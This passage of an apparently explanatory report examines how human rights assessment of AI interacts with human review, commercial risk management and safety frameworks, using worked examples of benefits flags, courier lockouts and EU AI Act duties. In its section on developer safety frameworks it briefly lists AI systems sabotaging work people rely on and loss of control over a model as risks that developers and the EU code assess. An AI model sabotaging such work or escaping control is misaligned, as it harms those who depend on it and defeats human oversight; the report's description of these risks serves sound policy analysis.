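Suppose the authority has reviewers examine each flag before it stops anyone's payments. The model wrongly flags 3,920 honest people, 980 of them in the ethnic minority. If reviewers clear 40% of the wrong flags in each group, 2,352 people remain wrongly flagged. The first row below shows the model alone, and the second shows the result of this review. In the third row, reviewers clear 20% of the wrong flags in the minority and 45% among everyone else.

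| | Minority still wrongly flagged | Others still wrongly flagged | Total | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 980 (10%) | 2,940 (3.3%) | 3,920 | 3 |
| Reviewers clear 40% in both groups | 588 (6%) | 1,764 (2%) | 2,352 | 3 |
| Reviewers clear 20% in the minority and 45% elsewhere | 784 (8%) | 1,617 (1.8%) | 2,401 | About 4.4 |

If reviewers correct the same share of wrong flags in both groups, they spare 1,568 people, but the ratio between the two groups' rates stays the same. If they correct a smaller share in the group that is wrongly flagged more often, both groups still have fewer wrong flags, but the gap widens to about 4.4-fold. This could easily happen if reviewers knew less about foreign documents or trusted people like themselves more. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Germans and Italians each preferred applicants of their own nationality.

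Reviewers clear 40% of all wrong flags in the second row and about 39% in the third, so a manager who saw only these overall figures would miss the difference and think the two teams were equally good.

The review may not lower any of the earlier ratings. The share of honest recipients who lose payments falls from 4% to 2.4%, but exposure was already low. It is still certain that someone will lose payments wrongly, so probability stays very high. A wrongful suspension is just as serious as before for those who suffer it. For equal treatment, the threefold difference still affects the whole minority. Adding reviewers does not by itself justify lowering a rating, but the assessment should include the numbers as well as the ratings, because the ratings alone would not show that 1,568 people keep their income as a result of the review.

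### Conditions for effective oversight

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a test developed by Sterz and colleagues. Under this test, an overseer is effective only if they have the power to act, know enough to recognise a problem, are in control of themselves (for example, not exhausted), and intend to do the job properly. For the benefits authority, these conditions lead to five practical requirements.

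The reviewer needs the evidence behind the flag, access to records the model did not use, and an understanding of where the model tends to go wrong. If the model used an out-of-date salary, a reviewer who sees only the same data can check its arithmetic but will probably repeat its mistake.

A reviewer must have the authority to clear a flag without asking permission. If clearing a flag requires a written justification and a manager's signature, while confirming it takes one click, the agency has designed its software to favor confirmation.

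**Time.** Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which domain experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. At the same pace, one reviewer could process all 5,120 of the benefits authority's flags in less than three working days. If each flag took 20 minutes, the reviewer would need about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of work.

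A competent reviewer has to understand both the benefit rules and the limits of the model. Reviewers can become less competent if they only check a machine's work and stop investigating cases themselves, so the authority should have them decide some cases from scratch.

An investigator whose bonus depends on the fraud they find has a reason to confirm the system's flags. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study put their employers' interests first even without such a bonus. The authority could give the review to a separate team and judge that team on whether its decisions are correct, including decisions to clear someone.

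Some of the workshop participants found better strategies than checking everything, such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to mark wrongly. Faas and colleagues found that participants also wanted a clear role, a meaningful contribution to the work and contact with other reviewers. These matter because a bored and isolated reviewer is likely to miss more mistakes. But if the authority's reviewers look closely only at borderline scores, they will give the least attention to an honest person with a very high score, who may need it most.

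### Systems that act in many steps

AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions by themselves, make oversight harder. An agent at the benefits authority might collect tax records, write to an employer, interpret the reply and draft a decision. A reviewer who saw only the draft could not tell whether the agent had misread the reply.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who use agents at work. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the task with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They found the agents' code difficult to review, and some treated passing automated tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Overall, they settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

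Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and all of them knew the technology well. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have more trouble. A benefits officer would probably be less experienced, and would have no equivalent of an automated test to check whether a suspension is fair. Setting limits in advance is therefore especially useful in public services. If the agent has no technical means of stopping a payment, preventing a suspension doesn't depend on someone noticing in time.

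### Evidence to demand before lowering a rating

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a deployer to describe how it will implement human oversight, but not to show that the oversight works. An assessor should still ask for evidence that it does.

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest evidence to obtain. As with appeals, a rate close to zero is alarming when most of the people flagged are honest. But a higher rate is not necessarily good. Suppose reviewers clear 40% of the honest people flagged and 10% of the fraudulent ones. That is 1,568 honest people and 120 fraudulent ones, an override rate of 33%. Reviewers who cleared the same share of cases at random would clear only about 1,292 honest people and about 396 fraudulent ones.

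The authority needs cases with known answers to tell these reviewers apart. It can mix deliberately wrong flags into the ordinary work and count how many the reviewers catch, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto the screens of baggage scanners. It should also include some flags it knows are correct, or reviewers could score perfectly by clearing everyone. The cases should be fictional, or the software should intercept them, so that the test never stops a real person's payments.

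Using more seeded cases gives a more precise estimate of the reviewers' catch rate. If they catch 20 out of 50, their true rate could plausibly be from 28% to 54%. If they catch 80 out of 200, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%. The authority needs enough cases in each group to compare them, since a test with mostly majority-group cases would not detect the unequal review in the table above. It should also compare the final decisions by group after review, because those are what recipients experience.

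Finally, the assessor should ask how many cases each reviewer handles in a day, how long they spend on each, and whether the seeded test took place under the same conditions. Reviewers who catch 40% of errors when work is light may catch far fewer when the model flags twice as many people. The authority could set a maximum workload, hold back any flags above it, and continue payments until a reviewer has time to check those cases.

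None of these figures exists before launch, but the authority can run a trial on cases that investigators have already resolved, as long as the reviewers don't know the outcomes. Until the trial has results, the assessor should rate the system as if the reviewers caught no errors. The authority should still appoint reviewers, because recipients are entitled to have a person answer for the decision.

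## Where rights assessment conflicts with commercial risk management

Most large organisations already keep a list of things that could go wrong, from fires to lawsuits, and they usually add new AI systems to it. The list exists to protect the organisation's goals, so when an assessor adds human rights to it, colleagues may take "risk" to mean a threat to those goals, while the assessor means harm to people's rights.

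### How the ordinary process works

The best-known description of the process is ISO 31000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) that gives guidelines for any organisation and any kind of risk. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" (quoted from the Slovenian national edition, SIST, 2018). The effect can be good or bad, so for a bakery that wants to open ten shops, an unpredictable flour price is a risk whether the price rises or falls.

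The organisation first decides how much risk it will take in pursuit of its objectives, and sets criteria for judging which risks matter. It then goes through four stages:

1. **Identify.** Staff look for events that could help or prevent the organisation from achieving its objectives.
2. **Analyse.** They estimate the consequences and likelihood of each event, and how well existing controls work.
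3. **Evaluate.** They compare the results with the criteria and decide whether to act.
4. **Treat.** They choose a response, check whether it works, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose a food delivery company has 20,000 couriers. Some rent their accounts to people who have not passed its background checks, which costs the company €500,000 a year in refunds and fines. The company buys software that compares a selfie with the photo on file before each shift and locks the account if they do not match. Over a year, the software wrongly locks out 400 honest couriers for two weeks each. Four of them make legal claims, which the company settles for €10,000 each.

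The company's criteria classify any expected loss below €100,000 a year as low. The risk manager follows every stage correctly and therefore records wrongful lockouts as a low risk and accepts it.

ISO 31000 does not require this result. It advises organisations to consider all their obligations, their voluntary commitments and the views of stakeholders, and says the justification for treating a risk is broader than economics. Stakeholders include anyone a decision can affect, so couriers count. A company could also adopt respect for their rights as one of its objectives, and a wrongful lockout would then be a risk to that objective. However, ISO 31000 leaves it to top management to decide how the organisation deals with conflicting objectives, so a company could still put a sales target ahead of couriers' rights.

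ISO is revising the 2018 edition. It began consulting on a committee draft of the third edition in January 2026 and had closed the comment period by June. The responsible committee also has a group on "societal risk management", but it is unclear from the name alone whether the new edition will give more weight to harm outside the organisation.

### Which AI standards cover harm to people

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published three standards that apply risk management to AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a separate AI Risk Management Framework. All four cover harm to individuals and society, to differing degrees.

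| Document | Status in late 2026 | Harm to individuals and society |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | General guidance from 2018, under revision | Relevant through the organisation's objectives, obligations and commitments |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | AI guidance from 2023, also a European standard since 2024 | Included, with a mention of human rights |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements from 2023, for which companies can seek certification | Covered by a separate impact assessment |
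| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance from 2025 on carrying out impact assessments | The main subject |
| NIST framework | Voluntary framework from 2023 | Included alongside harm to organisations and ecosystems |

ISO/IEC 23894 follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds advice about AI. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), asks organisations to examine how their systems could affect privacy, freedom of expression, employment and "human rights broadly". It warns that a system may affect more people than its developers expected. But it also says that risk management should address the organisation's needs and that the governing body defines the overall risk appetite, the amount of risk the organisation is willing to take.

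ISO/IEC 42001 goes further by treating the assessment of effects on people as a separate task. The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), puts the requirements for an AI risk assessment and an AI system impact assessment in different clauses. It also defines risk as "effect of uncertainty", without the reference to objectives. A certificate would show that the delivery company has a management system that meets the standard, but not that the facial check treats couriers fairly.

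ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025) explains how to carry out the impact assessment. It covers the people a system directly affects, benefits and harms, foreseeable misuse, and thresholds for sensitive uses. According to its introduction, an organisation can then incorporate the impacts into its overall risk assessment. This is a sensible way to use the findings, but it can also weaken them, because a serious harm to couriers may become one more input to an estimate of what the software will cost the company.

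The NIST framework likewise lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

Ceravolo, Damiani and colleagues (2025), in *HH4AI*, recommend ISO/IEC 23894 as a starting point for organisations preparing for the EU's AI Act while the official European standards are unfinished. The standard can help them organise the work, but it lets them choose their own risk appetite, whereas the law limits what they may do to other people.

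### Why standards bodies find rights hard to handle

The standards contain little about particular rights, partly because of how standards bodies work. The *Comparative study* (2025) by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, examines several of these bodies using their documents and discussions with their staff and technical experts. The most common difficulty it reports is translating a right into an engineering requirement.

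To set a standard for equal treatment of couriers, for example, a committee could require that no group's error rate be more than 1.25 times another's. Someone would have to justify that number, choose the groups, and decide whether a company may comply by making the software worse for everyone else. These are legal and political choices, and a committee of engineers has little authority to make them.

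A standard that requires a procedure, such as an impact assessment, is easier to write than one that sets a result. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) analyses more than 500 AI standards and discusses the trade-off between the two. Auditors can more easily verify that a company followed a procedure, but the company may do so superficially. A required result leaves the company free to choose its methods, but can be hard to audit and easy to game.

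The effects of a component also depend on what people build with it. If the software fails to recognise the face of a phone's owner, the owner can type in a code instead. The same failure in the delivery app costs a courier two weeks' pay. The committee that wrote the technical specification for comparing faces may have considered only how people unlock their phones.

Some experts in standards committees consider human rights "too political". ITU attributes this mostly to unfamiliarity with legal language and uncertainty about what rights mean for engineering decisions. This explanation may be too generous, because the same study reports that some states resist explicit links between standards and human rights, and training engineers will not remove that opposition.

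Membership fees and travel costs also favour large companies in technical standard-setting, and many human rights organisations have no clear way to take part. The UN human rights office described similar barriers in a 2023 report on the subject. The published standards can be expensive too. A courier would have to pay 181 Swiss francs to read ISO/IEC 42005.

Some standards bodies are making practical attempts to address human rights. In late 2025, ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, was preparing a proposal to ask about human rights when a project starts, when a draft is mature, and before publication. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet protocols, requires every specification to discuss security but has no such rule for human rights. It has nevertheless worked on preventing abusive partners from tracking people with Bluetooth devices. Engineers can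 evidently address a threat to a right once someone describes it specifically. But ITU found that progress depends heavily on individual champions, and that there is little evidence of how far organisations use existing guidance.

### Whose loss counts

If each courier normally earns €400 a week, the 400 people the delivery company wrongly locks out lose €320,000 in total. The company pays €40,000 in settlements. Its risk register, or list of rated risks, includes only the €40,000, because the company can quickly replace the couriers.

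The register also leaves out who those 400 people are. 300 of them are among the company's 5,000 couriers with dark skin and 100 are among the other 15,000, so a courier with dark skin is nine times as likely to lose work this way. An assessor would treat this as a serious threat to equal treatment even if nobody sued.

The company's rating, like the benefits authority's finances, depends on how many people claim. If all 400 couriers won €10,000 each, lockouts would cost the company €4 million.

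A commercial assessment treats harm as important only when the company expects to pay for it. That still includes some of the harm, since a newspaper investigation or a strike could cost the company far more than the settlements. The assessment also covers whether the company will have enough money to pay couriers next month, which matters to them but which a study of the facial check might miss.

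### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The company's board sets the risk appetite, and the company keeps the savings from the software. No board member will lose two weeks' income because a camera failed to recognise them. Under ISO 31000, organisations should consider stakeholders' views when they set their risk criteria, but they still decide what those criteria are.

Accepting some risk is reasonable when the company risks its own money. A board may accept a 5% chance of losing €1 million on expanding into a new city because its shareholders hope to profit if the venture succeeds. It has no comparable authority to decide that a 6% chance of a wrongful lockout is acceptable for couriers with dark skin. The couriers did not choose the risk, and discrimination law applies regardless of how much risk the board is willing to accept.

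An organisation that wants to use one process for both commercial and human rights risks can let its board set the limits on financial losses and take the limits on interference with rights from the law and the proportionality test. The board can make the rights limits stricter than the law requires, but not more lenient.

### Insurance, contracts and acceptance

ISO 31000 lists seven ways to treat a risk. The table applies them to the wrongful lockouts.

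| Treatment | What the delivery company might do | Effect on couriers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the activity | Stop using the facial check | No wrongful lockouts, though account renting continues |
| Take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity | Check faces before every delivery to catch more renters | More wrongful lockouts |
| Remove the source | Replace the faulty model | Fewer wrongful lockouts |
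| Change the likelihood | Have staff compare the pictures before locking an account | Fewer wrongful lockouts |
| Change the consequences | Pay couriers while it investigates | Each lockout does less damage |
| Share the risk | Buy insurance, or make the vendor pay for claims | None |
| Retain the risk | Record it and do nothing more | None |

Suppose the company buys insurance for €15,000 a year, and the insurer pays all settlements beyond the first €10,000. The lockouts now cost the company €25,000 instead of €40,000, so its risk has fallen by more than a third, but the software still locks out 400 honest people.

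Insurance can help couriers indirectly. It ensures there is money for compensation, and an insurer might refuse cover until the company tests the software on people with different skin tones. But buying insurance is no reason to lower the rating of the harm to couriers.

Contracts have the same limitation. A vendor's promise to reimburse the company for legal claims settles which business pays, but under the UN Guiding Principles the company must still deal with its own part in the harm. A contract could even make things worse for couriers, for example by requiring them to accept the software's decision as final.

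Companies ordinarily retain the risk of small losses and could not operate otherwise. Retaining a risk can also be appropriate when it involves a slight and justified interference with a right, such as asking couriers to upload a photo of their licence. But even a slight interference must pass the proportionality test, whereas a company can retain a financial loss simply because it is small.

### Gains to many and harm to a few

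The company might argue that the facial check is good for couriers overall. Suppose the other 19,600 couriers each earn €50 more a year because they no longer compete with people using rented accounts. Together they gain €980,000, about three times what the 400 lose, and most couriers might vote to keep the software.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support the automatic account locks, but a rights assessor would first ask whether the company could get the same benefit with less harm. If the software locks 2,400 accounts a year, 400 of them wrongly, having staff compare the pictures first might cost €5 per case, or €12,000 a year. Even if the reviewers missed some mistakes, the company could keep most of the benefit and avoid many of the 400 wrongful locks. The company seemed to face a choice between the interests of the majority and those of the minority only because the analysis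 left out this option.

Sometimes no cheaper or less harmful method exists, and the assessor has to weigh the benefits against the harm. Total income is not enough to judge this by, because it doesn't show that the 400 couriers get none of the extra earnings, or that there is a ninefold difference by skin colour, which would be extremely hard to justify.

### Confidentiality and disclosure

A company's lawyers may want to keep a rights assessment secret. If the assessment records the ninefold difference and the company keeps using the software, a courier could use the document in court to show that the company knew about the difference. The vendor may regard its test results as a trade secret. Publishing the exact match threshold could also help people who rent accounts evade the check.

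Without disclosure, a courier who is told only "identity not confirmed" might blame the lighting, when the real cause is a fault that affects thousands of people like them.

Requiring disclosure could make assessments less candid. Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025) reports that Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance argued on a panel that weak enforcement might encourage meaningful assessments. Companies may be more willing to look for problems if finding one does not automatically bring a penalty. This is plausible, particularly for early assessments, when a company can still change the product. But the same leniency lets a company find a problem and leave it unfixed. Protecting companies that promptly report and correct faults makes more sense than protecting every document they label confidential.

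Under the Guiding Principles, a company may withhold information to protect affected people, its staff or legitimate commercial secrets, but it should share enough for others to judge whether its response is adequate. The delivery company could publish the error rates by skin tone, what it is doing about them, and how to challenge a lockout. It could show the matching threshold only to a regulator or an independent expert.

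### The US State Department's profile

In July 2024 the U.S. Department of State tried to combine the two approaches in its *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, which suggests human rights measures for each of the four functions of the NIST framework.

| NIST function | Purpose | Examples of human rights measures |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set up policies and responsibilities | Publish a human rights policy, train staff, and plan how to retire a system that harms rights unacceptably |
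| Map | Understand the setting and identify risks | Consult affected communities and compare the system with alternatives, including ones without AI |
| Measure | Analyse and monitor the risks | Choose indicators of harm to rights, and involve assessors who did not build the system |
| Manage | Prioritise and respond | Give serious risks to rights high priority, report incidents publicly and provide redress |

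The Map function would be especially useful for the delivery company because it would require the risk manager to ask couriers about the facial check and consider a staff comparison before buying the software. A company that already used the NIST framework could do this without creating a new procedure.

Some conflicts remained in the profile. Its test of whether a system offered a "net benefit" for its purpose could let gains to most couriers outweigh discrimination against the rest, although its comparison with less harmful alternatives would catch some of these cases. It recommended setting priorities by likelihood, available resources and impact, whereas the Guiding Principles put severity first. Under the profile, no "undue" risks to human rights should remain after mitigation, but it did not define "undue". It also described redress offices as a point of contact for "users", which could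 exclude people such as a restaurant worker whose face appears in the background of a courier's selfie.

The profile was voluntary guidance that complemented President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. In April, the White House also replaced the memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI that the profile built on. The State Department has moved the profile to its archive of Biden-era web pages. A company can still use the profile's ideas, but not as a statement of current US policy.

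### A joint risk register

The UN Guiding Principles allow a company to cover risks to people in its ordinary risk management. The simplest way to do this is to describe each problem once, then rate the risk to people and the risk to the company separately. The delivery company's entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The facial check wrongly locks out honest couriers |
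| People affected | 5,000 couriers with dark skin, who face nine times the risk that others face |
| Right | Equal treatment (a separate entry covers the right to work) |
| **Rating for people** | Severity high, likelihood very high |
| **Rating for the company** | Expected loss low (€40,000 a year), likelihood very high |
| Justification | Fails the necessity stage, because staff could compare the pictures first |
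| Measures that protect people | Keep accounts open until staff have compared the pictures, replace the model, repay lost earnings |
| Measures that protect only the company | Insurance, the vendor's promise to pay claims |
| Residual risk to people | Unchanged until a trial shows an improvement |
| Residual risk to the company | Low |
| Responsibility | The head of operations makes the changes; a rights officer outside operations can take the matter to the board |
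| Information for couriers | Error rates by skin tone, how to get a review, and when to expect an answer |
| Next review | In three months, or when the vendor changes the model |

Neither a low financial loss nor measures that protect only the company can lower the risk rating for people. The rights officer needs direct access to the board because the head of operations' bonus may depend on reducing account renting. If the company has no data on skin colour, it would have to estimate error rates by skin colour from a test with paid volunteers.

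The Guiding Principles are stricter about gross human rights abuses. A company should treat the risk of causing or contributing to them as a legal compliance issue wherever it operates. It should not weigh funding to address that risk against funding for ordinary entries in its risk register.

Keeping the ratings apart can reverse the order of priorities, as in this extract from the company's register.

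| Event | Expected yearly loss to the company | Severity for people | Rank by company loss | Rank by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant recommendations fail on busy weekends | €900,000 | Low | 1 | 3 |
| The facial check locks out honest couriers | €40,000 | High | 2 | 2 |
| A stalker uses the app's live map to find and attack a courier | €10,000 | Very high | 3 | 1 |

An attack by a stalker ranks last financially because it is rare and might cost the company little. Separate columns let the board see that it needs to deal with both an expensive technical problem and a problem that could kill someone.

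### One process or two

A single process saves money because the rights assessor, the security team and the finance department all need to know what the facial check does, where its data come from and how often it fails. Without one, the same engineer may have to answer the same questions three times, and may give three slightly different answers. A single register also lets the board compare problems across products and see which ones nobody has addressed.

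A more important advantage is that directors already pay attention to the risk register. According to Digital Watch, Alexandria Walden of Google said at the panel discussion that the company's board reviews human rights risks, though she conceded that this did not mean Google handled them perfectly. Elina Thorström said the telecommunications group Telenor assesses human rights, security, privacy and data governance together. Both were describing their own employers, and neither account shows that an integrated assessment leads to better decisions than a separate one.

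The main objection to putting human rights risks in a commercial register is that they lose priority there. A board with half an hour to discuss its ten largest risks will probably rank them by money, and a risk such as stalking may never reach the agenda. Risk managers also have more experience estimating fines than judging how an attack or discrimination affects someone's life. Over time, they may describe every threat to a right as a threat to the company's reputation, because that is how they get a budget.

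The objection is convincing against a single score, but less so against a register with two ratings and a rule that severe harm to people must be reported to the board, whatever it costs the company. Small firms that cannot staff two processes have the most to gain from a shared one. A company whose main product is surveillance has more reason to keep a separate assessment team, because a serious finding could threaten most of its income.

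A company with a joint register can check whether it works by looking at whether last year's entries that were severe for people but cheap for the company received a budget as often, and were closed as quickly, as the expensive ones. If the company fixed its restaurant recommendations in a week but still has not fixed the live map after a year, the second rating is not influencing its decisions.

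## Where rights assessment conflicts with safety frameworks

A rights assessor has more in common with a safety engineer than with a finance director, because the assessor and the engineer both aim to protect other people. They disagree about residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation. An engineer may accept it even if the organisation cannot justify it to the people who bear it.

AI companies work with two kinds of safety framework. Product safety rules apply to systems with a known purpose, such as the nursing filter. Developers of the most capable models also have their own frameworks, meant to prevent catastrophes.

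### Acceptable risk under Article 9

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to manage the risks of a high-risk system throughout its life. The nursing filter's vendor would first list foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when hospitals use the filter as intended and when they misuse it in predictable ways. It would then address those risks in a fixed order: design changes as far as technically feasible, controls on whatever it cannot design out, and information and training for deployers. Finally, the vendor must judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

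The Article 9 duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider can stop the filter from penalising gaps in employment, but it cannot decide whether a particular hospital needs a filter. It can therefore comply without a proportionality test. Article 27 does not require one from the hospital either, so it is possible that nobody will ever carry one out under the Act.

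The Act does not define "acceptable". *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out that neither the Commission's impact assessment for the Act nor its recent guidelines contain a specific method for calculating risk.

### The draft European standard

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing prEN 18228, a risk management standard for Article 9. If the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators will presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

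In late 2026 the standard was still a draft. The committee finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). National standards bodies began collecting comments in May 2026, and the German consultation closed on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Publication is expected on 30 March 2027, about eight months before the high-risk rules start to apply. A separate standard on quality management was further ahead. The Commission announced that standard's citation in the Official Journal in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

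The draft text, part of which appears in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, gives more weight to rights than its origins in product safety might suggest. Unlike ISO 31000, it is explicitly not meant for managing risks to the organisation. It distinguishes absolute from qualified rights, and its definition of harm includes any interference with a fundamental right, even if it causes no damage and the person never notices. Covert surveillance is one of its examples. Under this definition, the vendor could not dismiss an intrusion into applicants' privacy on the grounds that nobody lost money.

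However, the draft requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk without specifying what level is acceptable. An informative annex, which providers do not have to follow, discusses how to set those criteria for interferences with rights. The draft also defines acceptable risk as a level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". That definition works reasonably well for products such as lifts and lawnmowers, which endanger more or less everyone who uses them, but badly for rights, because one purpose of rights is to protect unpopular minorities from society's current values.

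In its inquiry into the standards, the European Ombudsman observed that CEN and CENELEC have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how far to protect fundamental rights. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, doubted that standards bodies have the expertise or legitimacy to interpret rights. European products carry a CE mark to show that they meet EU requirements, but Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, note that the mark had never before certified compliance with fundamental rights. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make sure the standards bodies work more openly (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

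EDRi's *The role of standards and standardisation processes* called for the standards to cover only technical matters and leave the interpretation of rights to others. This would keep a committee from deciding how much discrimination is tolerable, but providers would still have to decide, and without guidance they would probably choose a level that suits them. A workable compromise would be for the standard to specify what providers must measure, such as error rates for disabled applicants, and for legislators and courts to set the limits.

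### Why acceptability fits injury better than discrimination

Suppose a hospital uses an AI pump to give patients painkillers. Nurses used to make 50 serious dosing errors per 100,000 patient-days, and the pump makes 10. The pump's rate is 5 for patients with light skin, who are 80% of the total, and 30 for patients with dark skin, because its sensor reads their blood oxygen less accurately.

A safety engineer could reasonably call the pump acceptable because everyone, including patients with dark skin, is safer than before, and anyone can check the figures against hospital records. A rights assessor would add that patients with dark skin face six times the risk of other patients, and would ask whether the manufacturer could fix the sensor. But the assessor would probably keep the pump in use in the meantime, since withdrawing it would injure more patients with dark skin.

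The nursing filter is different because its errors harm people who do not share its benefits. If the filter makes fewer mistakes overall than recruiters did but more mistakes about disabled nurses, the hospital and other applicants benefit while disabled nurses are worse off. The lower overall error rate does not answer the complaint of a disabled nurse who would have got an interview under the old system.

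Discrimination is also harder to count than injury. A patient who receives an overdose usually shows symptoms, but rejected nurses rarely learn why they were rejected, so the vendor could go years without recording any harm.

Finally, the law accepts some risk of injury from useful products but is much stricter about direct discrimination. If the filter deducted even one point from applicants for being women, the vendor could hardly defend this as a small residual risk. Indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a group, is lawful only if the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, and a low error rate does not remove this requirement.

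### Developers' capability thresholds

Anthropic published the first safety framework for highly capable models in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These frameworks have influenced laws in California, New York and the EU. The frameworks set capability thresholds, which specify the abilities that would make stronger safeguards necessary.

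The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Helps people with basic scientific training make a weapon, or replaces one of the few experts who could design a new one | Helps novices create known threats, or helps experts create new ones | Gives attackers enough help to increase severe harm |
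| Cyberattacks | None of its four thresholds is specifically about these | Automates attacks on reasonably protected targets, or finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems | Gives attackers enough help to increase severe harm |
| AI research | Replaces the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Greatly speeds up research, or makes it fully automatic | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates research teams |
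| Other thresholds | Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | None | Harmful manipulation |
| What crossing one triggers | Planned safeguards for that threshold, such as filters, tighter security and monitoring | Safeguards before release and, at the higher "Critical" level, during development | A review of the safety case before release and, for AI research, before large-scale internal use |

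Some thresholds are more demanding than they sound. Anthropic counts the pace of AI progress as doubled when two years' normal progress happens in one. If computing power and efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the pace would then mean a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one.

Crossing a threshold usually leads to more safeguards rather than a ban. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the stronger safeguards that level required for release. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Companies can also hold models back. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company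 had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Anthropic's public risk reports explain whether the company believes its models' benefits to the world justify their risks. In a rights assessment, a benefit such as cheaper medicines for millions of people would not by itself justify exposing others to a deadly attack. The company would also have to show that it could not achieve that benefit with less danger, for example by giving only vetted laboratories access to the riskiest functions.

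Anthropic also changed what it promises. Its previous policy committed it to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current policy separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if others don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

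This argument is hard to reconcile with the UN Guiding Principles, under which a company is responsible for its own part in a harm. A clothing company could not excuse child labour by saying that a competitor would otherwise employ the same children. But under the principles, companies should also consider whether ending a business relationship would itself harm people, so consequences still matter. The argument is stronger as a reason for continuing safety research than for releasing a particular model, because a developer can continue the research without releasing the model.

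### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU has turned part of this approach into law. Providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models must assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, and can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show compliance in another way.

Signatories must always assess four risks:

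- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Risks to fundamental rights are not on this list, but signatories must consider them when they look for other systemic risks, along with risks to public health, safety, public security and society as a whole. Signatories must therefore consider discrimination and threats to privacy, but they have to assess either one fully only if they identify it as a systemic risk. The first draft of the code, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among its main systemic risks.

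A provider can often argue that discrimination is not a systemic risk under the AI Act, because such a risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can also discriminate against disabled nurses. This limit is a sensible way to divide work between laws, since other rules cover hiring software. But if thousands of employers build their tools on the same model, its developer may be the only company able to correct the bias for all of them at once.

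The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code also requires providers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Providers must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A provider could make the same arrangements for risks to rights, but the code requires them only for systemic risks.

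The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Rights assessments have the same weakness because deployers mostly assess themselves.

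### Harms that cross no threshold

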